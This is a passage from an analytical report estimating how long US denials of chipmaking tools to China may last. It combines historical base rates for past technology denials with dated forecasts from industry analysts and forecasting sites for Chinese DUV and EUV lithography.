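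The small number of endings matters more. With only eleven, the 95 per cent range for the true rate is 4.6 to 16.5 per cent a year, which puts the chance of a denial lasting five more years between 44 and 79 per cent. For production at scale, the range is 70 to 93 per cent. These ranges allow only for chance and assume that the cases are comparable and independent. The five Chinese chip cases are not independent, because the same government pays for much of the work and the same toolmakers supply it. Without them, the chance is 68 per cent.

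Denials may also become less likely to end as they age. In their first five years, 6 ended in 56 case-years, or 11 per cent a year. After that, 5 ended in 63 case-years, or 8 per cent a year. This would make sense, because denials of easier items end early, but with so few cases the difference could also be luck. At the later rate, the EUV denial, now in its eighth year, would have a 67 per cent chance of lasting five more years.

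The buyers also differed in their aims and circumstances. The Soviet Union needed a working bomb, and its engineers could work from stolen American plans. South Korea and Argentina were small economies that depended on Washington, and both gave up their programs. No buyer in the older cases had a domestic market or an industrial base like China's, which is a reason to expect the denial of AI chips to end sooner than the historical rate implies. But none of them had to match a target that improved every year, which could make this denial last longer.

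China also needs several denied items at once. Suppose an AI processor needed three of them, each with an independent 63 per cent chance of staying unavailable for five years. The chance that at least one would still be missing is 1 − 0.37³, or 95 per cent. This is the best argument for controlling several steps of the supply chain. It is weaker in practice because Chinese engineers can sometimes work around a missing step, as SMIC does by printing a pattern in several DUV passes, and because a political bargain could release all the items together.

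### Dated forecasts for Chinese machines and chips

People who follow the industry can consider factors not reflected in a historical rate, such as the state of China's prototypes, but their forecasts vary widely.

A Reuters report of late 2025, reproduced on the industry forum SemiWiki, described a Chinese EUV prototype built partly with components from older ASML machines on the second-hand market. The government wanted working chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. The prototype had made none by August 2026, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026).

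In June 2026, 51 forecasters on the public forecasting site Metaculus put the chance that a Chinese fab would have a volume production process using EUV before 2033 at 87 per cent (*Will a Chinese fab have a volume production process that uses EUV*). In September, analysts at the bank UBS compared China's lithography industry with ASML in 2004 (Tom's Hardware, *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'*). They did not expect a viable Chinese EUV machine within a decade (The Next Web, *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML's top tool this decade*).

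| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Immersion DUV | EUV | Chips overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASML's chief executive | 2024 | | | China 10–15 years behind, so level in 2034–39 at the earliest |
| People close to the Chinese project (Reuters) | Late 2025 | | Working chips from the prototype in 2030 | |
| Goswami | February 2026 | | | Good enough for most uses by 2030; parity in about a decade |
| Dylan Patel, SemiAnalysis | March 2026 | Fully Chinese machines by 2030 | Pre-commercial machines by 2030 | |
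| Low and colleagues | June 2026 | Commercial scale in the mid-2030s | Commercial scale in the late 2030s | |
| Metaculus | June 2026 | | 87% chance of volume production before 2033 | |
| UBS | September 2026 | Volume manufacturing in 2028–31 | No viable machine before 2036 | |

Some of the disagreement arises because the forecasts concern different events. Patel expects "pre-commercial" EUV machines by 2030, but Low and colleagues point out that ASML had such machines from 2006 and commercial production began only in 2019. Adding those 13 years to China's 2025 prototype gives 2038, which is close to Low and colleagues' own forecast. Questions on forecasting sites also define the event differently. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a Chinese organization produce EUV photolithography machines* required machines that could process at least 90 wafers an hour. A Metaculus question asking when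 China would acquire domestic EUV had a median answer of May 2027.

Low and colleagues chose ASML because it is the only company that has done this. A single case gives a starting point but doesn't show how much the timing could vary. China could be faster because ASML has shown which approach works, second-hand parts are available, and the state does not need a profit. It could be slower because ASML drew on the best optics, laser and component makers in several countries, while China has to develop many of these industries itself. Low and colleagues treat the late 2030s as a starting estimate to adjust, and say that any forecast of success in the 2020s needs strong justification.

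In July 2026, a month after they published their forecast for DUV, The Information reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai was mass-producing immersion DUV machines and that SMIC and two other chipmakers would receive some that year. ASML's shares fell more than 7 per cent. The news doesn't yet refute the forecast, which concerned large-scale commercial use for 7-nanometre chips, although ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) presented it as a refutation. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that the company had delivered five machines, for a less advanced process, and that factories were still testing them.

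China imported about 180 DUV machines from 2021 to 2024, so at five a year it would need 36 years to build as many. ASML makes about 130 a year. China's output will presumably grow if the tests go well, and for immersion DUV, UBS's range of 2028 to 2031 now looks more plausible than the mid-2030s.

For EUV, the Metaculus forecast gives an 87 per cent chance of volume production before 2033. That leaves a 13 per cent chance that the denial lasts the six and a half years from June 2026, which implies a yearly rate of about 31 per cent. The table's rate for production at scale is 3.5 per cent, and the top of its range is about 7 per cent. If Low and colleagues' forecast means an even chance by 2038, it implies about 6 per cent a year. The Metaculus forecasters may be counting a small production run as volume production, or they may know that China is unlike any earlier buyer. If neither is true,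 they expect one of the hardest machines ever built to arrive faster than almost anything in the record.

The forecasts of overall parity are the least reliable, because it is unclear what China would have to match. Goswami expects the controls to hurt China badly for three to five years, and then the pattern of India's nuclear programme to repeat, but faster. But India is still far from parity in supercomputers, nearly 40 years after the first refusal. His more modest forecast, that by 2030 China will make chips good enough for most civilian and military uses, does not require parity and is easier to believe.

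Based on these forecasts, the two lithography denials will probably end at different times. If the president signs the MATCH Act this month, its controls would run until the end of 2031. UBS expects Chinese factories to have immersion DUV machines in volume by then, but under most of the forecasts that give dates, China will still lack a commercial EUV machine.
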